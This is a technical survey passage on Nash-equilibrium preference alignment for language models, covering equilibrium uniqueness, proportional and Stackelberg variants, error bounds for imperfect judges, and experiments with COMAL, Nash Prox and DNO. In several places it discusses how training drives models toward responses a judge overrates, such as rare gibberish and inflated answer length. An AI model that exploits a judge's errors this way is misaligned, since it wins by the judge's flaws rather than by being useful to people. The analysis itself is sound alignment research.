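The game with a KL penalty always has exactly one equilibrium, and so does the original game if there is a Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues add that the equilibrium is also unique if no two responses tie and the top responses form a cycle of three. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of a second equilibrium is zero.

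Chen and colleagues nevertheless write that preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. This is wrong for random payoffs but may be true for a language model's responses, which are not random draws. Two responses may differ only by a comma, and two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem may be equally good in every way the judge can detect.

Suppose we add an exact copy of response a, called a′, to the three-response game. The copy ties with a and has the same win rates as a against b and c. If we merge the two copies, any equilibrium of the new game becomes an equilibrium of the old one, whose only equilibrium gives 4/11 to a, 3/11 to b and 4/11 to c. So b and c keep their probabilities, and a and a′ share 4/11. Any split works, because the two responses are identical and no opponent can gain from how the probability is divided.

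The equilibria of a preference game always form a convex set, because if no response beats π₁ and none beats π₂, then none beats a mixture of the two.

Several equilibria can also exist without ties, but only by coincidence. Suppose we replace the copy of a with a new response d, which wins 42.5% of the time against a, 20% against b and 80% against c. The old equilibrium remains, and there is a second one that gives 40% to d, 30% each to b and c, and nothing to a. Only the first would remain if d won 42.4% against a, and only the second if it won 42.6%, so a small change in one win rate can replace a with d entirely.

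The equilibrium is just as sensitive when a and a′ are near-copies. If the judge prefers a′ to a 50.1% of the time, the only equilibrium gives the whole 4/11 probability to a′. But a policy that gives it all to a has a duality gap of only 0.0007, far too small for a developer to measure. So in practice, near-copies create a large set of policies that are almost equilibria.

### The same guarantee with different margins

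Exact copies have the same win rates against every opponent, so how the probability is split between them affects only style and variety. In other games, the choice of equilibrium also changes the margin over weak opponents.

Suppose responses x and y tie, while x beats a third response z 51% of the time and y beats it 99% of the time. No response beats x or y, so every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. These equilibria win between 51% and 99% of the time against z, depending on how often they choose y. They all have a duality gap of zero, so a developer who looks only at the gap cannot tell them apart.

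### Why the starting model decides

A small KL penalty selects the equilibrium nearest the reference model. To see why, let π̂ be any equilibrium of the original game. In the penalized game, π_β has a payoff of at least zero against every opponent, including π̂:

π_βᵀMπ̂ − β·KL(π_β‖π_ref) + β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≥ 0

No policy beats π̂, so the first term is at most zero. The other two terms must then add up to at least zero, and dividing by β gives

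KL(π_β‖π_ref) ≤ KL(π̂‖π_ref).

The penalized solution π_β is therefore never farther from the reference than any equilibrium of the original game. If the reference gives every response positive probability, π_β approaches the set of original equilibria as β shrinks, so it must approach the one nearest the reference. That equilibrium is unique because the set is convex and the KL divergence is strictly convex.

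When a and a′ are exact copies, the nearest equilibrium splits the 4/11 between them in the same ratio as the reference. If the reference assigns 15% to a and 5% to a′, the equilibrium assigns them 3/11 and 1/11. Plain self-play also preserves this ratio, because it multiplies the probabilities of responses with identical win rates by the same factor.

The reference model also determines the choice between near-copies unless β is tiny. When the judge prefers a′ to a 50.1% of the time, the penalty lets the odds of a′ against a rise by a factor of about exp(0.00036/β), which is an increase of about 4% at β = 0.01. The judge's slight preference outweighs the reference model's probabilities only at a value like β = 0.0001, where the odds rise about 38-fold.

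Optimistic weights has no reference policy, but Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for it. If some equilibrium has full support, the algorithm converges to the equilibrium nearest the starting policy in KL divergence. Every response then ties with every equilibrium, so each step changes the policy's KL divergence from all the equilibria by the same amount, and the one that was nearest at the start stays nearest. If the starting policy is uniform, the limit is the equilibrium with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one.

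Without full support, the path matters as well as the starting point. In the game with x, y and z, no equilibrium ever gives z. While z is still fairly common, y gains on x because it beats z more often. From a uniform start, different methods therefore end at different equilibria:

| Method | x | y | Win rate against z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, with β shrinking to zero | 50% | 50% | 75% |
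| Moving reference, with β = 0.1 | 46% | 54% | 77% |
| Self-play or optimistic weights, with very small steps | 34% | 66% | 83% |

None of them finds the equilibrium that always answers y, although it does at least as well as the other equilibria against every opponent. Once z has disappeared, the payoffs no longer favor y.

Sampling noise can also shift the balance between tied responses, because there is no payoff difference to correct the shift. Suppose each round adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the log-odds of x against y. After 100 rounds, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 1, enough to change the odds almost threefold. A fixed KL penalty that removes a tenth of the accumulated error each round would hold its standard deviation to about 0.23. A developer who wants to keep the starting model's variety therefore has reason to use a penalty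 even when convergence doesn't require one.

### Whose preferences the equilibrium reflects

If there are no ties, an equilibrium uses only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. Suppose π sometimes gave a response from outside the set. An opponent could copy π but redraw whenever that happened. It would tie on π's responses from inside the set and win more than half the time on the others, so π would not be an equilibrium. (If π never gave a response from the set, any member of the set would beat it.)

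A Condorcet winner forms a Smith set by itself. When the set is larger, the equilibrium may leave out some of its members. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses, where every contest ends two to one. The first three form a cycle, and the fourth beats the first but loses to the other two. All four belong to the Smith set, but the equilibrium gives probability one third to each of the first three and zero to the fourth.

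The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium can also differ greatly from people's first choices. Suppose 40% of a population shares Ana's ranking (red, blue, green), 35% shares Carla's (blue, green, red) and 25% shares Bob's (green, red, blue). Red then beats blue 65% of the time, blue beats green 75% and green beats red 60%. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) solves this kind of game for any shares below one half, giving each option a probability of one minus twice the share of people who rank it second.

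| Policy | Red | Blue | Green | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| In proportion to first choices | 40% | 35% | 25% | 47% |
| Always the response that is hardest to beat | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Always the response with the highest Bradley-Terry score | 0% | 100% | 0% | 35% |

More people favor blue than green, but the equilibrium gives green the higher probability. This happens because the equilibrium protects against rivals and has no term for representing groups, not because the calculation is flawed.

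### Changing the payoff

One might hope to fix this by replacing the win rate with another payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games whose payoff is Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) for some function Ψ. They assume that there are no ties and that Ψ is continuous at one half. The equilibrium then stays inside the Smith set in every game exactly when Ψ satisfies two conditions:

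- Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) whenever t < ½
- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t

The win rate satisfies both, and so do the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), but the two payoffs can lead to different mixtures. In the original three-response game, the log-odds give 38% to a, 24% to b and 38% to c, while win rates give 36%, 27% and 36%.

The second condition matters in practice because some trained preference models give values of P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) that do not add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that training on such a model may produce responses outside the Smith set. Evaluating each pair in both orders and averaging the results makes the values add up to 1, but it cannot correct a wrong majority verdict.

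Preference matching is a more ambitious goal. If Bradley-Terry scores r explain the preferences, the target policy π* gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). When 51% of people prefer one of two answers, π* gives that answer 51% of the time, whereas the equilibrium policy always gives it.

Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff in a natural class makes the target π* the only equilibrium for every possible π*. In this class, the payoff for two different responses is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, which can be inferred from the comparisons. The payoff for two identical responses is a constant, and neither payoff depends on n, the number of possible responses.

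The reason is that a unique equilibrium at π* must leave the opponent indifferent among all n responses. When n is at least five, this forces the payoffs into the form

- c + k·π*(y′)/π*(y) for two different responses
- c − k(n − 1) for two identical responses

where c and k are constants. The second line can be independent of n only if k is zero. But then every payoff equals c, and every policy is an equilibrium.

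If the payoff may depend on n, then c = 0 and k = −1 work. The player then earns n − 1 for matching the opponent's response exactly. With 10^100 possible strings, this is an enormous reward for an event that would almost never occur in training.

The theorem does not cover games with a penalty or bonus. Suppose the payoff is the log-odds and each player also gets a bonus equal to its policy's entropy. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the log-odds are r(y) − r(y′), so the best response to any opponent is a policy proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the target. Shi and colleagues note that Jiancong Xiao and colleagues had already achieved preference matching in reward-based training by changing the training objective.

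### Proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues drop the equilibrium as a goal and try to give each response a probability close to the share of people who like it best. Pairwise comparisons alone don't determine these shares. If half a population ranks three responses a-b-c and the other half c-b-a, every pairwise comparison is a tie. The same is true if half ranks them b-a-c and the other half c-a-b. But b is nobody's favorite in the first population and the favorite of half the people in the second.

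The comparisons do set an upper limit on the share of people whose favorite is y. These people all prefer y to each alternative, so their share cannot exceed y's lowest win rate against any single alternative. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit. In the example with 40%, 35% and 25%, the limits equal the true shares, so the policy reproduces them exactly.

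Always choosing the Condorcet winner conflicts with proportionality because it gives minorities nothing. With only two responses, however, proportionality lowers the win rate only modestly, even in the worst case. A proportional policy's win rate against the best opponent is lowest when public opinion splits 75 to 25, where it is 43.75%.

Kim and colleagues' method has a parameter that shifts probability toward responses with high limits and, at the extreme, selects the Condorcet winner. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. The equilibrium policy won 77% of the time against random recommendations but gave zero probability to some people's favorite movies. The most proportional policy won only 60% of the time, but it gave every movie at least 49% of its proportional share. The most proportional policy is also harder to manipulate, since a group with share w can never raise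 its favorite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences.

Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on a 3-billion-parameter language model and compared it with DPO, not with an equilibrium method. On artificial questions about favorite colors, the proportional method won less often against the original model than DPO did (62% versus 86%) but preserved more of the minority choices. On ordinary instructions the differences were small, which they attribute largely to noise in classifying the answers.

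Proportional methods give an answer more probability when it can be worded in more ways. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer a to answer b, and a has ten equally good wordings. In the limit, the probabilities of each wording and of b are in the ratio 50 to 49, so b gets only about 9% of the total. The preference-matching target also gives b about 9%. In the equilibrium, the wordings of a share the probability that a already had. To avoid the problem, a proportional method would have to count kinds of answers instead of individual strings.

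### Answering in turn

Pásztor and colleagues have the players move one after the other, as in a Stackelberg game. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower sees that answer and tries to produce one that the judge prefers. With KL penalties on both players and a reference model that gives every response positive probability, this game has a unique solution. Without penalties there is always a solution in which neither player randomizes, but it may not be the only one.

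In the original three-response game, the leader always answers c, because the follower's best reply beats c 80% of the time but beats a or b 90% of the time. This makes the leader's first answers consistent but gives up the 50% guarantee. Against a rival that can see the answer, the leader loses 80% of the time, slightly less than the 86% for the ordinary equilibrium.

The follower is useful when a user can ask for another answer. Suppose three groups of equal size have the rankings of Ana, Bob and Carla, and the user wants one particular color. Independent draws from the equilibrium produce that color within three attempts 70% of the time, while a follower that moves to the next color in the cycle after each attempt always produces it within three.

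Pásztor and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model to play both roles. According to the preference model used in training, its first answers were about as good as those of a model trained with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of the time, and its second answers beat its own first ones 60.5% of the time. When the Nash-MD model was also told to improve its answer, its second attempt won only 49.3% of the time, so the gain did not come just from trying again. At 8 billion parameters, the second answers scored higher than the first on AlpacaEval 2.0 (44.6% versus 35.0%) but followed checkable instructions less reliably (61.9% versus 71.7%).

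### More than two players

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a single opponent is too narrow a test, so their method has the model compete against several policies at once, usually its own earlier versions. If all the players share a judge and end up with the same policy π, each response's average win rate against the opponents equals its win rate against π. The equilibrium condition is then the same as with two players, so extra opponents may stabilize training but do not make its target more representative. The convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

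In a second version, each player has a different judge, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and Wu, Huang and colleagues offer no convergence guarantee for it. This version produces one model per judge, so the developer still has to choose among them. With three judges, the models scored 56.0%, 57.6% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.3% for the shared-judge version and 56.1% for INPO.

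## What do errors in the judge, the samples and the optimization do to the guarantee?

If a judge errs by at most five percentage points on every pair of responses, the equilibrium computed from its judgments still wins at least 45% of the time against every rival. But training data limit only the judge's average error, and optimization can lead a model to the rare responses where the errors are largest. Noisy win rates and unfinished training also weaken the guarantee, and the proven bounds on their effect become looser as the KL penalty gets smaller.

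### A judge with a small error on every pair

Let P now stand for the preferences we care about, such as those of a population, and let P̂ be the judge's version of them. Suppose P and P̂ differ by at most ε on every pair.

If a policy has a duality gap of δ under the judge, no rival wins more than ½ + δ/2 of the time according to the judge. A win rate is an average over pairs, so a rival's true win rate exceeds the judge's figure by at most ε. No rival therefore truly wins more than ½ + δ/2 + ε, and doubling the excess over one half gives

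true gap ≤ δ + 2ε

This bound cannot be improved. If people prefer a to b with probability ½ + ε but the judge's estimate is ½, a policy that always answers b has a gap of zero under the judge and a true gap of 2ε.

An error in the judge can change the policy far more than it changes the policy's gap. If people prefer a to b 51% of the time and the judge puts it at 49%, the judge's equilibrium always gives b, the wrong answer, but b still wins 49% of the time. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "fragile consensus" and proposes choosing the policy with the best worst case over all rivals and all judges within a total KL divergence ρ of the estimated one. If the true preferences lie in that set, the true win rate is at least the worst case, leaving aside the KL penalty. Because ρ limits the total divergence across all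 pairs, a ρ of 0.2 can let the preference on a single pair move from 50% to 80% if the others stay fixed.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the idea on 60 cyclic games with three responses, each with one slim margin and two wide ones. At ρ = 0.2, the robust policy's worst-case payoff was 0.031 higher than the ordinary equilibrium's, which was 96% of the possible improvement. But robust policies trained for ρ = 0.4 did worse than the ordinary ones when the judge's error was small.

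The convergence theorem covers only the average policy over a short list of responses. Unless a further condition holds, it also leaves an error of at least ρ/(4β). With ρ = 0.2 and the penalty weight used in these games, β = 0.05, that error would be at least 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

### Training data limit only the average error

A judge is trained on comparisons between responses that some model produced, often the reference model. Good accuracy on these comparisons shows that the judge's errors are small on average over them. Suppose a judge is off by 40 points on every pair that includes one particular response, and exact on all other pairs. If the reference model gives that response 0.1% of the time, the judge's root-mean-square error over pairs from the reference model is only 1.8 points.

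The earlier gibberish example is more extreme. There, the judge overrates a string that the reference produces about twice in a billion answers. If people would never prefer that string, the judge's root-mean-square error is below 0.01 points. But the equilibrium of the unpenalized game always produces the string, so its gap is 0 under the judge and 1 under people's actual preferences.

To turn an average error into a guarantee, we need to know how far the competing policies depart from the data. Let C(π) be the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π. It equals 1 for the reference itself and 1/π_ref(y) for a policy that always answers y. If ε is now the root-mean-square error over pairs from the reference, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the judge's error on the win rate between π and π′ to

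ε · √(C(π) · C(π′))

### Best-of-Nash: an exact solution with an inexact judge

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, study a method called Best-of-Nash that needs no training. It therefore isolates the effect of the judge and the samples. For each prompt it works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model.
2. Ask the judge for the win probability of every pair.
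3. Find the equilibrium of this small game by linear programming, and draw the answer from it.

Let C be the largest value that C(π) takes for any policy. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the true duality gap is at most 3εC if N is at least 4·log(2/ε)·C. According to the judge, no sampled response beats the computed mixture. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound limits the judge's error in that comparison, and the large sample makes it likely that the strongest rival response is among the N. If the linear program is solved approximately, the bound grows by twice the error of that solution.

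No other method can guarantee a gap more than about 8.5 times smaller. An example with K responses that the reference gives equally often, so that C = K, shows why. The judge slightly prefers the first response to each of the others, which tie with one another. People might prefer the first response to the second by three times the judge's margin, or they might prefer the second to the first. Both cases are consistent with the judge and with the same average error, so no method can tell which one holds. Every method therefore has a gap of at least εC/(2√2) in at least one of them.

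The size of C is a problem. C(π) is convex in the policy, so it is largest for a policy that always gives one response, and the worst such response is the one the reference gives least often. C is therefore one over the smallest reference probability, which is at least the number of possible responses, or 10^100 for strings of twenty tokens.

Counting kinds of answers instead of strings helps, but the requirements are still hard to meet. With 1,000 equally common kinds, C is 1,000. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would then require an average error of at most 0.003 percentage points and about 44,000 samples per prompt.

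Score-based methods need much less coverage. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Audrey Huang and colleagues in which the loss from an imperfect reward model grows only with the square root of a coverage constant. That constant also measures coverage of only one policy, the one the method is trying to match.

In practice, Hosseini and colleagues used 64 samples, far fewer than the theorem requires. The small sample has a benefit, because no response can become more than 64 times as likely as it is under the reference. The gibberish above could appear at most once in 7.6 million answers, about as rarely as with a KL penalty of β = 0.1. But the same limit keeps excellent answers rare if the reference hardly ever gives them.

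On HelpSteer2, a set of general requests, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against a fixed answer from 44.1% to 68.8%, as judged by a separate language model. Picking the response with the highest average win rate did almost as well, at 67.9%. In 73.8% of the samples checked, that response was also a Condorcet winner among the 64 responses, so both methods gave the same answer. These win rates measure success against one fixed opponent and are little evidence of the size of the duality gap.

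A variant called Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with optimistic updates and outputs the average policy, with a bound of 5εC. Averaging takes little computation here because each policy is a list of 64 probabilities rather than a separate network.

### Why a game needs data on every opponent

Suppose a fixed dataset contains only responses a and b, which tie. There are a million other responses. One of them, the spoiler, always beats one of a and b and ties with the other. The rest lose to a, b and the spoiler.

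Always answering b is an equilibrium if the spoiler beats a, and always answering a is one if it beats b. The data contain the equilibrium response in both cases, but the learner can't tell from the data which case holds. Whichever of a and b the learner favors, the spoiler may win at least 75% of the time. Picking from the million unseen responses doesn't help, because nearly all of them lose.

This trap could not exist with Bradley-Terry scores. Since a and b tie, they would have the same score, so a response that beats one would also beat the other.

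Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove a general result for games with several steps. To find the equilibrium policy, a learner needs data that cover that policy paired with every possible opponent, a condition called unilateral coverage. Data that cover only the equilibrium policy are not enough. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that they are also not enough in preference games, despite the symmetry of these games, even if the learner knows that the true preference function is one of a small set. *REBEL* (2024), which extends a reward-based training method to general preferences, also needs unilateral coverage, and its guarantee applies only to the uniform mixture of all the policies in a run.

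These are worst cases, and *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that in some games the data need only cover the opponent that looks strongest under an optimistic estimate from that data. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives a method with a bound in which a better-covered opponent can replace a poorly covered one if it is nearly as strong. This helps when strong opponents resemble the data, but not against the spoiler, which resembles nothing in the data.

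### Why fresh samples may not find the missing responses

Most of the training methods described earlier collect new verdicts during training, but if the model never produces the spoiler, they collect no verdicts on it.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that this can make INPO extremely slow when the penalty is weak. In one game with β = 0.01, a run with fewer than about nine billion samples has at least an even chance of never bringing the duality gap below a fixed constant. This threshold grows like e^(1/(4β)), so at β = 0.1 it is below two samples and no longer matters. With a small β, even responses that the reference policy almost never produces can matter at the regularized equilibrium.

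The proposed remedy, ENPO, trains a second policy to find responses that the collected data cover poorly and on which the current model and some alternative still disagree strongly. It also adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the last one. ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, but the number of comparisons in a round grows with the cube of the round number, so round 100 alone takes about a million. The theorem also concerns the best policy of the run, and finding that policy requires comparing duality gaps, which are hard to measure.

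A cheaper version, DENPO, approximates the explorer. Its authors trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with several step sizes. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the untrained model scores 34.8%:

| Step size | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 4 times larger | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 times larger | 30.2% | 58.3% |

DENPO tolerates large steps much better, and its best score is higher. The results don't show how much of this is due to exploration, because DENPO also includes the stabilizing term and selects its training pairs differently.

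### What noise and unfinished steps leave behind

Even with a perfect judge, training has to estimate win rates from samples. Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO still converges at its usual linear rate, but only to within a certain distance of the regularized equilibrium π_β. If each estimated win rate has independent noise with variance σ² and there are n responses, the remaining divergences are at most

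KL(π_β‖π): 4σ² · log(3n)/β

KL(π‖π_β): 8σ² · log(3n)/(ηβ²)

More rounds do not lower these floors. Weakening the penalty tenfold, which brings the target closer to the original equilibrium, raises the first floor tenfold and the second about a hundredfold. The second floor also grows with the number of responses, because the theorem requires smaller steps η when there are more responses.

The formulas can greatly overestimate the divergence. In the three-response game with β = 0.1, five comparisons for each win rate and the largest step the theorem allows, the first formula gives a floor of 4.4 nats, while a linear approximation near the equilibrium puts the actual divergence at about 0.01 nats. At β = 0.01 the estimate rises to roughly 0.1 nats, so noise causes more error when the penalty is weak, which is consistent with the theorem.

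The approximation also suggests that smaller steps reduce the damage, which the formulas above do not show. Horwitz and colleagues prove a bound for a related game in which players care about bad outcomes as well as the average. In their bound, smaller steps reduce the effect of random noise but not of systematic bias. The bias in their game comes from estimating a nonlinear measure of risk with few samples, and they can estimate and subtract it. Smaller steps also do not reduce the effect of a judge's consistent preference for long answers, but this bias cannot be detected from the judge's verdicts alone.

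Methods that solve a series of inner games have another floor, because they never solve any of them exactly. At an exact solution, all responses have the same payoff after subtracting the penalties. Let r be the largest amount by which any of these payoffs still differs from a common value when the inner loop stops. For the proximal point method behind Nash Prox, Tiapkin and colleagues bound the remaining divergence from the regularized equilibrium by

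2r²/β²

plus a term that shrinks with each outer round. To keep this floor at 0.01 nats, r must be at most 0.7 percentage points when β = 0.1 and 0.07 points when β = 0.01. Checking this for a language model would be difficult, since r depends on the responses that the model rarely gives.

### When the policy is a neural network

The EGPO theorem assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately. Tiapkin and colleagues instead analyze self-play policy gradient, the simple method equivalent to online IPO, for policies that depend on shared weights. Their proof requires

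βm ≥ G²

G limits how fast the policy can change as the weights change. The constant m sets how steep the loss must be when the policy is far from its best response. The squared gradient must be at least 2m times the possible improvement.

If the loss were fixed, enough steepness would guarantee convergence by itself. In self-play, the best response moves whenever the policy does, and it moves a lot when β is small because it depends on win rates divided by β. The condition ensures that the policy approaches the best response faster than the best response moves away.

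This condition is demanding. If each response has its own adjustable score and the equilibrium is uniform, it requires a β of about 1, and a penalty that large left the model in the three-response game hardly better than the reference. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. With separate scores, small exact steps near the equilibrium lead toward it for any positive β. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the condition is necessary for networks or only for the proof.

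The moving target also makes noise more harmful, because a random error in an update shifts both the policy and its best response. The proof therefore uses a batch size proportional to the number of updates. Halving the final error takes about four times as many comparisons for a single prompt, and about sixteen times as many for many prompts with a general parameterization.

Nash Prox avoids the condition on β through its extra penalty. Tiapkin and colleagues, who proposed Nash Prox, compared it with other methods in a simulation where a neural network chose among a fixed set of actions, with preferences that depended on a random matrix. EGPO's two steps were not enough to stabilize training. All the rival methods got worse at times, and Nash Prox did best on average over 25 runs. The comparison favors their own method, but it shows that a linear rate proved for separate probabilities need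 not hold for a neural network.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose β = 0.1, the judge's root-mean-square error over pairs from the reference is five percentage points, and training ends 0.01 nats from the regularized equilibrium. Suppose also that the trained model departs from the reference about as much as a policy that picks the best of eight samples, so it is 1.2 nats from the reference and C(π) = 4.3.

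The table gives the most that each source of error can add to a rival's win rate above 50%, for two rivals. One picks the best of eight samples from the reference. The other picks the best of 64, which puts it 3.2 nats from the reference, with C(π′) = 32.

| Source of error | Bound | Best-of-8 rival | Best-of-64 rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | β × (rival's distance from the reference − model's distance) | 0 points | 20 points |
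| Noise and unfinished training | √(remaining divergence/2) | 7 points | 7 points |
| Judge | ε · √(C(π) · C(π′)) | 21 points | 59 points |

Against the first rival, the model is guaranteed to win only 22% of the time. Against the second, the guarantee is empty.

The judge's error is the largest term in both columns. If the judge were within five points on every pair, the last row would be 5 in both columns, and the guaranteed win rates would be 38% and 18%. The penalty would then be the largest term against the more distant rival.

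More rounds and larger batches reduce only the middle row. A weaker penalty reduces the first row but lets the model move farther from the reference, which increases C(π) and the judge's row. The judge's row is for the worst case, where the judge's errors are concentrated on exactly the pairs that these two policies produce. Training pushes toward this case because it favors responses that the judge overrates.

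New comparisons between the model's own answers and those of its strongest rivals would help most. If the judge's average error on those pairs were also five points, the error could raise a rival's win rate by at most five points.

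## What have runs on language models shown, and how near to equilibrium did they come?

Methods that search for an equilibrium have usually beaten simpler preference training in head-to-head comparisons, but no published run appears to show how far the resulting model was from equilibrium. Most comparisons include only a few other models, and the judge used in training often picks the winner as well. When a model got worse late in training, the cause is rarely clear from the published results.

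### Long runs with a moving reference

For the first version of COMAL, in 2024, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, for up to 42 rounds. Each round used about 10,000 prompts, one sixth of the UltraFeedback training set. The current model answered each prompt five times. A preference model with 8 billion parameters then compared the answers in pairs, and the best and worst answers became a training pair.

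Iterative IPO improved fastest at first. After one pass through the prompts (six rounds), it fell behind the other methods while its answers quickly grew longer. INPO, which keeps a fixed reference, did better but declined after five passes. COMAL followed the same path as INPO for two passes, then moved its reference and kept improving until the sixth pass.

The table gives COMAL's win rate against each rival, first with each method's best checkpoint and then with its last. The judge used in training also decided these comparisons.

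| Rival | Best checkpoints | Last checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| IPO, one pass | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, η = 100 | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| INPO, η = 500 | 51.3% | 56.8% |

With 805 test prompts, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so COMAL's 51.3% win rate against its closest rival is statistically a tie. In this run, COMAL's peak was hardly higher than INPO's, but its performance stayed closer to that peak afterwards. COMAL cut its nominal step size from 500 to 100 when it moved the reference, so either change could explain its stability.

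In the 2026 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 18 rounds and made the comparison cleaner by keeping η at 500 for every iterative method. COMAL won 56.9% of the time against iterative IPO and 57.9% against INPO.

COMAL's win rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were higher (60.2% against iterative IPO and 64.2% against INPO), but they are harder to interpret. Iterative IPO and INPO both deteriorated sharply in the seventh round, so the comparison uses their sixth-round checkpoints. COMAL and INPO follow the same procedure for the first six rounds, so the 64.2% roughly compares the finished COMAL model with an earlier version of itself. INPO could run for all 18 rounds with a much smaller step (η = 10), but then it lost to COMAL 86% of the time. COMAL started with the large step and switched to the small one, but the other two methods were not run with that schedule.

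COMAL's advantage over iterative IPO mostly disappeared under a different evaluator. When GPT-4 compared each model with a fixed baseline, iterative IPO scored slightly higher in three of four cases. On Arena-Hard, for example, the Llama model trained with iterative IPO scored 43.8% and the one trained with COMAL scored 41.3%. Liu and colleagues point out that beating one fixed opponent is not COMAL's objective, but part of its head-to-head advantage may still be specific to the training judge.

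Moving the reference might make the model lose general abilities, but COMAL's Llama model stayed within about three points of the starting model on tests of mathematics, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

### A comparison with a separate judge

Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with a 2-billion-parameter judge and used a different, 27-billion-parameter judge to compare the resulting models. Nash Prox won 56.3% of the time against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO, with 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 points. The main difference between Nash Prox and online IPO is the extra pull toward a moving average of past weights, so this result supports the idea that slowing the model's change during training helps.

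Online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, even though online DPO's fixed point is generally not the equilibrium of the penalized game. A better theoretical target therefore did not produce a better model in this experiment.

The comparison omits Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken around 1,000 GPU-hours. Nash-MD was slow because it had to sample from its mixture, and EGPO was slow because the available implementation repeatedly moves the optimizer's data in and out of GPU memory.

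### Three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization

Tsai and colleagues published their study of DNO in November 2026 but ran the experiments in the second half of 2024. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 for three rounds, each on a different third of UltraFeedback's prompts. In the main runs, the model in training wrote five answers to each prompt and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then scored all six from 0 to 6.

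An answer with at least five points became a winner, and any answer at least two points below it became a loser. The required margin was only one point when the model's answer beat GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o tends to rate its own answers highly. A full run took 35 to 45 hours on four GPUs and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o.

GPT-4o was also the opponent and the evaluator in the main test, which used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0.

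| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| After round 1 | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| After round 2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3,626 |
| After round 3 | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for comparison | 41.4% | 39.9% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B, before training | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
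| After round 1 | 9.9% | 10.6% | 2,424 |
| After round 2 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 5,365 |
| After round 3 | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |

The trained 8B model scored higher than the 70B model from the same family. Offline DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers, reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.0% on Llama and 7.1% on Mistral. SPPO and online DPO ended with lower scores than the starting model, but Tsai and colleagues tuned only the learning rates for these two methods and drew no conclusions about either.

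Llama's length-controlled win rate against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, rose in every round, from 49.6% to 70.2%. Mistral's rose from 18.4% to 38.7% by round 2, then fell to 38.2%.

GPT-4o wrote example answers, scored the training data, served as the opponent and judged the outcome. In each round, a GPT-4o answer won in between 23% and 67% of the training pairs, so some of the improvement may be that the models sound more like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which judges clearly favored models trained on the judge's own data, and favored models trained on data from a related model less strongly.

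They also replaced GPT-4o as the annotator with a larger open model from the same family as the model being trained. Llama then kept 62% of its gain against GPT-4o, and Mistral kept 82%, so the method does not depend on a proprietary annotator. But GPT-4o was still the evaluator, so the smaller gains could mean either that the open annotators scored responses less well or that their scores were less like GPT-4o's.

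Mistral's answers grew to more than five times their original length, and about 5% of Llama's final answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit. The scoring instructions did not control for length, and DPO-type losses can widen the gap between winning and losing answers by making answers longer. In the original DNO study, answers also at least doubled in length. Length-controlled scores rose too, which is consistent with more informative answers, but Tsai and colleagues have not checked whether the length correction works for answers this long.

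**Ablations.** They removed parts of the method one at a time, using a separate configuration of the Llama run:

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No GPT-4o answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
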